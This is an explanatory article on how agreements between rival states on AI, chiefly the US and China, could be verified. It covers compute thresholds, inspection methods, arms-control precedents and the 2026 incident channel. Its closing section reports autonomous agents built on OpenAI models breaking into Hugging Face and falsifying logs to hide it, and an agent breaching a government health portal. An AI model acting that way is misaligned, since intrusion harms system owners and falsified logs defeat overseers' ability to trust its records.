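# International monitoring of AI agreements between rival powers: how much access it needs and what it can detect

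## What a monitoring regime for AI would have to check

International monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) means gathering evidence on whether states are keeping an agreement about how they develop or use it. Such an agreement might ban the largest AI projects, slow them down, or only require each side to tell the other about them. Rival states have monitored nuclear weapons for decades but have almost no experience monitoring AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence" and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither includes any means of verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Nearly everything more ambitious exists only in research papers and draft treaties.

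### Chips, power and training runs

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. In a training run, computers adjust those numbers repeatedly until the model does well on its training data. Developers then refine the model's behaviour (fine-tuning) and put it to use (inference). *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists three ingredients of AI: data, algorithms and compute, or processing power. Data and algorithms are information, so they can be copied onto a drive, and it is hard to prove that no copy exists. Most proposals for monitoring AI start from compute because it is physical.

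Large-scale AI often needs thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make computing power attractive to regulators: outsiders can detect it, officials can count it, suppliers can withhold it, and only a few companies can make it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms produce the high-speed memory that sits beside them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Chips are usually compared in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about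 10 megawatts around the clock.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a run is subject to mandatory declaration, monitoring or a ban. Some proposals also limit processing speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats a compute threshold as an initial filter for picking out runs that deserve a closer look, and as a poor measure of how dangerous the resulting model is.

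Where the threshold sits decides what monitors have to look for. If a run needs $C$ operations, and $n$ chips each perform $s$ operations a second at a fraction $u$ of their peak speed, it takes

$$t = \frac{C}{n \, s \, u}$$

seconds. An H100 peaks at roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second in the number format common for training, and 40% of peak is a reasonable guess for a well-run job. On those figures 100,000 chips need about 290 days for a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes the same 290 days on just 100 chips, which fit in a shipping container.

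Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a level of compute above which training would be prohibited. Those levels range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP, and the most powerful systems of 2024 took around $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. To enforce the highest limit, inspectors would have to find a site that uses roughly as much power as a large power station produces, while the lowest would require them to find hardware that fits in a shipping container. A threshold meant to track a capability also has to keep falling, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute.

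### What counts as a good check

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process that members of an agreement use to assess one another's compliance. Monitoring is the part of verification that gathers evidence. They give verification three purposes: to catch violations, to discourage states from attempting them, and to let compliant states show that they are complying. A government that is keeping its word has its own reason to want inspection, because a rival that can see its restraint has less reason to race.

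Effectiveness is how likely a regime is to detect a significant violation in time to respond. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for reliable warning before the cheating state has gained a meaningful advantage. A workable regime must also keep false alarms rare, since each one causes a dispute between governments that already distrust each other.

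Intrusiveness is how much access a method needs and how much it reveals beyond the fact being checked. An inspector who only has to count the chips in a hall may also learn who uses them and how the site is guarded. More access generally provides more certainty but also exposes more secrets, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

### Four things to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break the job into four subgoals. Their scheme starts with declarations. Every organisation with a large computing cluster reports, confidentially, what it owns and what it did with it. Monitors then have to establish that:

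- The declared models and outputs really came about in the declared way. A state might otherwise report a weather simulation and train a language model.
- The declared work has the properties that the rules require. A state can be perfectly honest about a training run and still break the agreement, for instance by using forbidden biological data or by skipping a required safety test.
- The declarations account for all large-scale use of the data centres that monitors know about. Without this check a state could describe what half its chips did and keep quiet about the rest.
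- No large data centre has stayed out of the declarations altogether, and neither has any scattered collection of chips that adds up to one.

If all four hold, no large-scale violation can have taken place. "Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude smaller uses, because checking those would mean intruding on ordinary computing and even consumer hardware. This leaves a gap, since an advanced model may be able to do harm without running at scale.

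A regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. Suppose inspectors would catch nineteen out of twenty violations inside declared data centres but only one in four hidden sites. A state that knows this will build a hidden site, so the regime's detection rate will be close to one in four, however good its inspections of declared data centres are. Baker and colleagues add that this rule of thumb fails if a state splits unreported work between declared and hidden sites so that each part looks too small to matter.

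The search for hidden data centres is probably the weakest part of most designs. Harack and colleagues explain that, in general, a state can prove it has something by showing it, but proving that it lacks something takes a great deal of evidence and still leaves some doubt. Counting chips helps, because the world's stock is finite and each chip that monitors account for cannot be in a secret building. But even if monitors accounted for 95% of 20.2 million chips, about a million would still be missing, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise conclude that, as the threshold falls, the search for hidden capacity fails before other parts of a regime do. Technical work on the known sites has moved faster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, uses the same four subgoals to define its scope.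 Its method records the data that enter and leave a cluster, which helps to check whether declarations about that cluster are accurate and complete, but it does not address undeclared hardware.

Even a regime that met all four subgoals would show only that states had kept the technical rule. It would not show whether a rule such as "no run above $10^{25}$ FLOP" prevents the harm that worried the negotiators, a question Baker and colleagues say they do not answer.

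### Six layers of evidence

For the checking itself Baker and colleagues propose six "layers". Each one is a family of methods that could, if it worked fully, cover all four subgoals without help from the others:

1. Security features inside the AI chips keep trustworthy records of what the chips have run.
2. Network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips, let monitors compare the traffic with the declared work.
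3. Analog sensors such as power meters give an estimate of how much computing took place, while trusted machines re-run samples of the declared work to see whether the results match.
4. Whistleblower programmes give staff a safe and confidential way to report violations.
5. Interviews with staff may bring out inconsistencies that documents do not show.
6. National intelligence agencies look for violations with their own spies, intercepts and hacking.

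With the layers combined, a state that cheats has to evade all of them at once, and evading one can expose it to another. For example, tampering with chips requires engineers, who might reveal it. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress on many open problems. The three layers that rely on people are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work.

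A breach of an AI agreement is harder to hide when more people have to keep it secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Fewer people will need to be in on the secret as AI systems take over more of the engineering, though people will still have to build the data centres.

### From satellites to chips

In an early classification, Wasil and colleagues sort ten monitoring methods into three classes by whose permission they need. The classes run very roughly from least to most intrusive.

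National technical means, such as remote sensing, do not need the consent of the state under suspicion. Commercial satellites resolve details smaller than a metre, and infrared images can detect the heat from a hall full of chips. These images show that a large facility exists and roughly how big it is, but they do not show what the machines inside are computing. A state can also bury the building or pump its heat into a lake to make it harder to detect. Baker and colleagues therefore rank satellite images as only a supplement.

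Access-dependent methods require the inspected state's consent. In a data-centre inspection, officials could compare the chips' serial numbers with a declared inventory and read the chips' activity logs, if they keep any. This would show how much computing power is present and give some evidence of how it is used. It would also let foreign officials into a building that may serve banks, laboratories or an army. The known ways of cheating are to move hardware before the visit and to falsify the logs.

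Hardware-dependent methods need chip makers to change their products. With location tracking, each powerful chip would carry a unique identifier and report its location. Millions of chips already in use lack this feature. Tracking could reveal a diverted shipment that satellites would not detect. It would also reveal where military chips are, which Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist.

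The ordering is only approximate, because methods that need more consent don't always expose more. Stealing a power company's records requires no consent and may reveal a lot. A chip that sends a signal only when someone breaks a rule would need an elaborate agreement between governments and manufacturers, but it could reveal less than an inspector's afternoon visit.

### Why rivalry makes it harder

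A domestic regulator can demand records, impose fines and, if a company resists, go to a court whose rulings both must obey, but rival states have no such court. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate linked to the United Nations, can report a violation but leaves enforcement to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and Baker and colleagues assume a similar division for AI. The injured state would have to respond with sanctions, export controls or withdrawal from the agreement. It would also have to work out whether a company that broke the rules acted without its government's knowledge or with its approval, a question that rarely arises in domestic regulation.

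Monitoring between great powers also has to withstand espionage. A domestic regulator rarely has to assume that the firm it inspects has an intelligence service behind it, but rival states must assume this of each other. The inspected state will worry that a rival's monitoring device contains a hidden function for spying or sabotage. The inspecting state will worry that the chips themselves, designed and built under its rival's control, give false reports. Some recent chips offer confidential computing, which lets agreed code run on private data and release only the result. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks this is probably good enough for checking commercial models but would not rely on it against a serious attack by the United States or China.

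If AI is a special case, it is because a modest lead might become decisive. A state that secretly pushes ahead with AI might gain a military advantage that others cannot undo, whereas a company that cheats on a safety rule gains market share. The state's rivals will therefore want much more certainty before they hold back, and will want violations found sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Two years in, with far more compute, it would need 5.74 months. Inspectors who take eight months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough in the first year of the agreement but too slow in the third. These figures are illustrative and depend on assumptions such as compute doubling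 every six months, but the catch-up time seems almost bound to shrink as long as chip production continues.

Some contests over AI are less severe than this, and competition can be smaller in three senses that do not always occur together. The first is that there may be fewer parties. Gan, drawing on older work in international relations, notes that cooperation is easier among few players. A deal between two states also needs fewer inspectors and fewer compromises than a global treaty. But a deal between Washington and Beijing would have the highest stakes of any, even with only two parties.

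The competitors may also be subject to the same legal system, as rival companies in one country are. They still have trade secrets to protect, but a court can punish cheating, and no country's survival depends on the outcome.

The stakes may also be lower because the promise is narrower. Breaking an agreement to warn each other of accidents does far less damage than breaking an agreement to stop building advanced AI. Narrow promises also need less checking. If a state only wants to prove that it trained a particular model in a particular way, monitors need to check only that work and don't have to search for hidden data centres.

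## When rival states have accepted inspection, and when they have refused

Arms control is uncommon. Rival states have signed well-known treaties on warships, missiles and nuclear tests, but for most weapons, in most periods, they have built what they could afford. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats this as a puzzle, because arming is expensive and often leaves the balance between two rivals roughly unchanged. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. An agreement that kept the same balance at lower spending would leave both rivals better off.

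Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse inspection because of a transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring must make cheating visible enough that it isn't worthwhile (the transparency requirement), without giving the monitoring state so much military information that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal (the security requirement). For some weapons, no level of access meets both requirements. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state that means to comply can prove it by letting the other side look.

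### A deal without inspectors

The paper models this as a game between two states, A and B. Each round, A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in a new weapon, and A may or may not notice. If the investment succeeds, B reveals the weapon at once to gain bargaining power. A can also abandon bargaining for "costly conflict", which includes war, sanctions, air strikes and an arms build-up of A's own.

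Without a deal, B arms and A either puts up with it or fights, and both outcomes waste resources. In a deal, A gives B better terms for as long as B holds back, and withdraws them if it catches B investing. Suppose that B admits no inspectors, so that A has only its spies, intercepts and satellites. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a "closed deal" is possible exactly when

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W - V)$$

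where:

- $\delta$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that gives the worth of a payoff next round compared with the same payoff now.
- $\lambda$ is the chance that one round of investment produces the weapon.
- $\tau$ is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- $S$ is the surplus, meaning what the two sides together gain from keeping the deal, over all future rounds, compared with what they would get if it collapsed.
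- $k$ is what one round of investment costs B.
- $W$ is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon.
- $V$ is what B receives if A catches it and the deal collapses.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most that A can offer B for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that B would lose the offer by cheating. B loses it if the weapon works, because A then sees the weapon, or if the weapon fails and A detects the attempt.

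Suppose, purely for illustration, that $\delta = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.2$, $k = 0.1$, $S = 1$ and $W - V = 3.5$. The temptation is $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 3.5 = 0.53$, and the left-hand side is $0.18 + 0.72\tau$. The deal holds if $\tau$ is at least $0.35/0.72$, or about 0.49, so A has to catch roughly half of B's unfinished attempts in each round. This standard is fairly relaxed. If B kept trying until it got the weapon or A caught it, it would get the weapon about one time in three, and trying would still not be worth the risk. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws a compatible lesson from nuclear history, that good verification avoids worst-case thinking.

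The required detection rate is very sensitive to the other numbers, though. If B's chance of success per round rises from 0.2 to 0.3, A must catch 91% of unfinished attempts instead of 49%. If the weapon is more decisive, so that $W - V$ is 5, A must catch 86%. If the arms race that the deal prevents is worse, so that $S$ is 1.5, A needs to catch only 24%. Gan finds that a pause on AI becomes easier to break as chips accumulate, which in this model means that $\lambda$ keeps rising.

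Two of the model's simplifications matter for AI. First, it includes no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that a deal gets harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because A will sometimes punish B even though B kept its word. Second, the model assumes that both sides know all the payoffs. Nobody knows what a lead in AI is worth, and a government that believes such a lead would be decisive will set $W$ much higher than one that doesn't.

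### What inspectors add, and what they give away

If spies and satellites fall short of the required $\tau$, B can raise it by admitting inspectors. Inspectors who could go anywhere without notice would push it close to 1. Coe and Vaynman show that if this access revealed only whether B was complying, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, A would see B start to arm and respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. The deal therefore makes neither side weaker, and it saves both money. The proof assumes rounds short enough that B cannot arm much before A can react.

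In practice inspectors see other things. A state that has toured its rival's bases knows better where to aim, so openness raises A's payoff from conflict and lowers B's. This produces a further condition, which rearranges to

$$W_o^A + \left[\lambda W + (1-\lambda)V_c - \frac{k}{\delta}\right] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

Here $W_o^A$ is A's expected payoff from a conflict with B when B is open to A's inspectors. The bracketed term is B's expected payoff from expelling the inspectors and arming, where $V_c$ is B's payoff when there is no deal. The right-hand side is the total value in dispute over all future rounds. The deal has to give each side at least as much as it could get by abandoning it, and if those two amounts add up to more than the total, no division will satisfy both.

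In the same example, the total is 10. Suppose that without a deal A gets 8 and B gets 1, while conflict destroys the remaining 1, and that $W$ is 4.5. B's option of expelling the inspectors is then worth about 1.59, which leaves at most 8.41 for A. If inspections improve A's prospects in a conflict by more than about 5%, A would rather attack than continue inspecting. B can foresee this, so it never admits inspectors.

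How much an inspection reveals depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear weapon, with a ban on building it into weapons. Production is slow and takes large plants, of which there are few. Building the weapon is quick, could happen on any number of military bases and looks like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need much more access to a country's armed forces to check for it. Coe and Vaynman use the same reasoning to explain why the nuclear deal between the United States and Iran gave inspectors thorough access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

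The same inspection can also reveal more in a secretive state where the army runs the factories than in a state with a free press and privately owned factories, where inspectors learn little that is new. A visit to the secretive state may expose the quality of its weapons, the condition of its economy and quarrels among its officials.

### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors had to establish that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. American intelligence could not have done this alone. Iraq had concealed the scale of its nuclear programme before the war and hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Outsiders learned of the hidden parts only when President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

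Convincing inspections therefore had to include the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also ran his bodyguard. The United States was meanwhile helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime, according to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

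Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Senior American officials took its obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. The case is strong evidence that a state may refuse inspection even when it has no weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is harder to accept, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and the United States had been trying to remove Saddam for years. A clean inspection report might not have changed either government's plans.

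Iraq's experience also weakens the case for a popular remedy, a neutral inspectorate that would in theory avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complies and keeping everything else confidential. This works only if the inspected state believes that its rival has no agents in the inspectorate. Iraq suspected that its rival did, and it was apparently right.

### Warships, but not armies or aircraft

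Between the two world wars, the great powers discussed limits on all their main forces but agreed only on naval limits. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 capped the number, tonnage and guns of large warships. Neither provided for inspection, which was not needed because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. Small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, but nobody thought they mattered much.

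Armies and air forces were different because a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France would not accept limits on these forces without inspections. The inspections could have worked, since the Allies had already imposed intrusive supervision on defeated Germany and even the French conceded that it was effective. Britain refused similar supervision because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France had seen what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. American officials likewise feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

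The naval limits restrained one kind of military spending until Germany and Japan abandoned them in the mid-1930s, but other weapons programmes continued throughout. For land forces, Coe and Vaynman mention a drastic alternative, a ban on making all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked compliance without having to distinguish lorries from military vehicles, but every country would have had to give up lorries for civilian use as well.

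### Three inspections or seven

American officials understood the trade-off from the beginning of the Cold War. In a 1951 report, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. The agency then tried to work out which side would learn more.

Talks on banning all nuclear tests failed over inspections. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The Soviet side regarded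 compulsory inspections as espionage, according to documents that Coe and Vaynman collect in an online appendix. The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground tests, the only kind that would have required visits.

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missile forces at existing levels, with inspectors on the ground to check. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. Eight years later the two countries signed the SALT I agreement, which had no inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit reconnaissance satellites, which by then provided a reliable count of missile silos. Satellite images showed the launchers but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited launchers.

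*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the same success differently. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched its space rockets and long-range missiles from the same pads with the same boosters, so observers could not easily tell the two programmes apart. By the end of the decade the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. On this account, these changes made the programmes easier to distinguish, whether or not cameras had improved. Both explanations may be right. The first suggests that better sensors could make AI agreements easier to monitor, and the second that monitoring could become easier if permitted and forbidden projects came to look different from outside.

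### A sensor at the factory gate

The best example of rivals accepting intrusive inspection is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Satellites were not enough to monitor these missiles, because their launchers could move at night. In the first talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and Moscow refused. As agreement came closer, American officials realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth aircraft and radar. The proposal would even have let inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether.

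One Soviet factory was particularly hard to monitor because it made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow, and the two missiles had identical first stages. Inspectors who opened every canister would have learned a great deal about a legal weapon. The Americans instead stationed inspectors at the factory's exit with an X-ray type of sensor that could measure the second stage, where the missiles differed, and reveal little else. Inspectors also told the two apart by their neutron emissions, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). Moscow watched the arrangement closely and later accused the Americans of recording images a few centimetres larger than agreed.

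The Soviet leadership had also come to see inspections as less dangerous. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders outvoted him, having concluded that inspections would embarrass the army but do little to weaken the country.

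The final treaty allowed short-notice visits and permanent monitoring at one production site on each side, and ended inspections after a set period. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. They accepted this risk because, as the chief American negotiator later wrote, near-certainty would have required measures that put American secrets at risk.

### Two properties of a technology

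Vaynman and Volpe ask why some technologies suit agreements like these and others do not. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain the difference. They rate each technology on two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how its makers develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. A treaty needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely both the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors who come to check one item will see many others, so each visit reveals more.

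They then apply the scheme to 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed over time, which makes 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles. Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Secrecy is the main problem, so states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Military use is hard to tell apart** | Detection is the main problem, but states can accept intrusive inspection. Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | The "dead zone", with almost no agreements. Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

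Nuclear technology shows that states can accept inspection even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and only someone inside can tell which. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency learn little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors on the agency's teams would steal nuclear trade secrets. They raised no wider military objection, and saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

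Anti-satellite weapons were not isolated from other military and civilian technology. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. In the talks of 1978–79, the Soviet side wanted the planned American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was not a weapon. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration said that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections might disclose too much. Two more rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed.

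The Biological Weapons Convention is the one agreement that Vaynman and Volpe place in the dead zone, and it has no standing verification regime. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and inspecting the building around it may expose a company's trade secrets. Even after the discovery of an enormous secret Soviet programme, the United States opposed routine inspections in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence work, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite. Daley adds that later negotiations also broke down over commercial confidentiality and export controls, so the technology made the politics harder but was not the only obstacle.

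### Where AI data centres fit

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because a military AI system may look exactly like a civilian one unless inspectors can examine its inner workings, and because AI is spreading through so many products and weapons that an examination could expose much else. They expect the obstacles to international control of military AI to be insurmountable. Help Net Security points out that INF inspectors could measure neutrons, whereas a model's code and weights (the numbers that make it up) give no external sign of how it will behave in a crisis.

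This verdict fits military applications better than it fits computing power. The 24 technologies are all weapons or weapon platforms. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left out components such as microprocessors, so their evidence doesn't cover the chips that an AI agreement would count. They believe that including components would have strengthened their result, since no treaty limits them, but they concede that states have had little reason to want such treaties. A compute threshold also differs from most arms limits in that it can apply to civilian and military training runs alike. Inspectors then only have to tell a run above the threshold from everything else the chips might be doing, whether the run is civilian or military.

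Which precedent fits a data centre seems to depend on what the agreement limits. A cap on the number or size of large clusters somewhat resembles the naval treaties, because a hall of chips is big, takes time to build and uses a lot of power. A rule about what the chips compute is much closer to the dead zone, because one cluster may serve both civilian and military users. Daley lists what a monitor might learn while checking that a training run stayed below a threshold: how fast the state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Negotiators could avoid the need to look inside by capping all large clusters whatever their purpose, but this would sacrifice much of the civilian benefit, as a ban on lorries would.

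For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend limits on behaviour instead of possession. A state can often see what another state does with a weapon even if it cannot check whether that state has one. But it finds out about a violation only after the damage has happened.

### The case for domestic politics

Other works take espionage seriously but regard domestic politics, rather than secrecy, as the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman include Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) among them. On this kind of account, treaties fail because factions within each government cannot agree on how much checking is enough.

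Coe and Vaynman answer that disputes between hawks and doves within a government matter only because monitoring reveals more than whether a state is complying. Hawks want more monitoring than doves because they think cheating is more likely or more dangerous. If monitoring revealed only compliance, a government could adopt the level that satisfied its most suspicious faction and sign the treaty.

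The answer is convincing for hawks whom enough inspection would satisfy, but it does not cover people who demand inspection because they expect the other side to refuse it. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes made proposals that it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would reject them and leave Washington with the moral high ground. The 1963 dispute is also hard to explain this way, because four extra visits a year can hardly have decided the balance of power, although the two governments also disagreed about how inspectors would work. Even the INF Treaty is ambiguous, because better sensors reduced the exposure, but the Soviet position also changed because different people won the argument in the Politburo. If the severity of the trade-off depends on what a country's leaders believe, it is hard to separate from their politics.

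Recent events give the political explanation more weight. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, provided for on-site inspections and data exchanges until it expired in February 2026. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control") notes that the war in Ukraine had already disrupted the treaty's verification, and argues that a lack of political will is likewise the main obstacle to AI arms control. Daley takes the trade-off seriously but also accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. The two explanations are compatible if political will determines whether governments seek an agreement and the trade-off limits what they can agree on.

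### Better monitoring is also better spying

Satellites eased the trade-off for missile silos, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) finds that only some technologies have this effect. Small, cheap satellites should make agreements more likely because they show more from outside a country's borders and would take the same pictures with or without a treaty.

Tools that need the inspected state's cooperation have to meet a harder requirement, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. The monitoring side must be able to limit what it collects and prove that it has done so. Human inspectors meet this requirement poorly because the host can decide where they go and confiscate their notes, but can't stop them looking around or check what they remember. A fixed camera with an agreed field of view does better. Old and familiar equipment has an advantage because the host already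 knows what it can do.

AI does badly as a monitoring tool by this standard, although it is very good at sifting images and sensor data. The inspected state cannot tell what a rival might deduce by using AI to analyze a few harmless-looking measurements. The rival could explain how its software works, but only by revealing its own secrets, and even its engineers may not fully understand the software. Vaynman concludes that AI will, on balance, make arms control agreements less likely. Some of her reasons are dated, such as how easily researchers could fool image classifiers in 2021. But the concern about what a rival could deduce gets stronger as AI improves.

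Daley extends this worry to AI agreements. He considers a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Even if each side reports only its total chip use, the other may learn over time how often a laboratory runs experiments. By combining the totals with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and published papers, it may also learn when the laboratory's next model is due. The other side can store the reports, so the reporting state has to consider what a future AI system might extract from them as well as what today's analysts can.

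In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises $\tau$ and $W_o^A$ together. Daley's central claim is that the resulting problems reinforce one another. As a rival's analysis improves, the monitored state has reason to share less. This leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents of the agreement in the rival state can use to demand more access. More access exposes more secrets, so the monitored state becomes even more guarded. AI also helps a cheating state evade detection, which gives those opponents another argument.

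Daley does not estimate how strong this cycle would be, but the INF Treaty suggests that good design can interrupt it. The sensor at the factory gate let inspectors identify a banned missile without learning much about the legal one. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls filterability. The evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He regards it as still conjecture that anyone can build such a system for a data centre and make it hold up against a hostile state.

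## The US–China incident channel and advance notice of large training runs

Washington and Beijing have so far accepted much less than the agreement Daley describes. The talks and incident channel they promised in 2026 give neither government a right to inspect anything, so each discloses only what it chooses to. That probably made the arrangement easy to accept, but neither side can use it to confirm much.

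### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing, because diplomats and White House generalists ran the talks without support from a technical agency. President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Beijing announced a new dialogue as a formal result, but Washington issued no matching statement at the time.

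The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called an exchange during trade consultations in September its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

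Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both said they had established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and would establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government kept the usual term and promised the exchange "in" November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

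Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and discussed AI. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge to cooperate more on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Bessent announced an understanding that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, and that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

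It is less clear whether the dialogue itself met. Neither government seems to have publicised a separate session of technical officials in Shenzhen, a definition of an incident, or a date for opening the channel. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

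### How a warning would travel

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents tried to conceal the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA describes both incidents as the kind of event the channel might cover.

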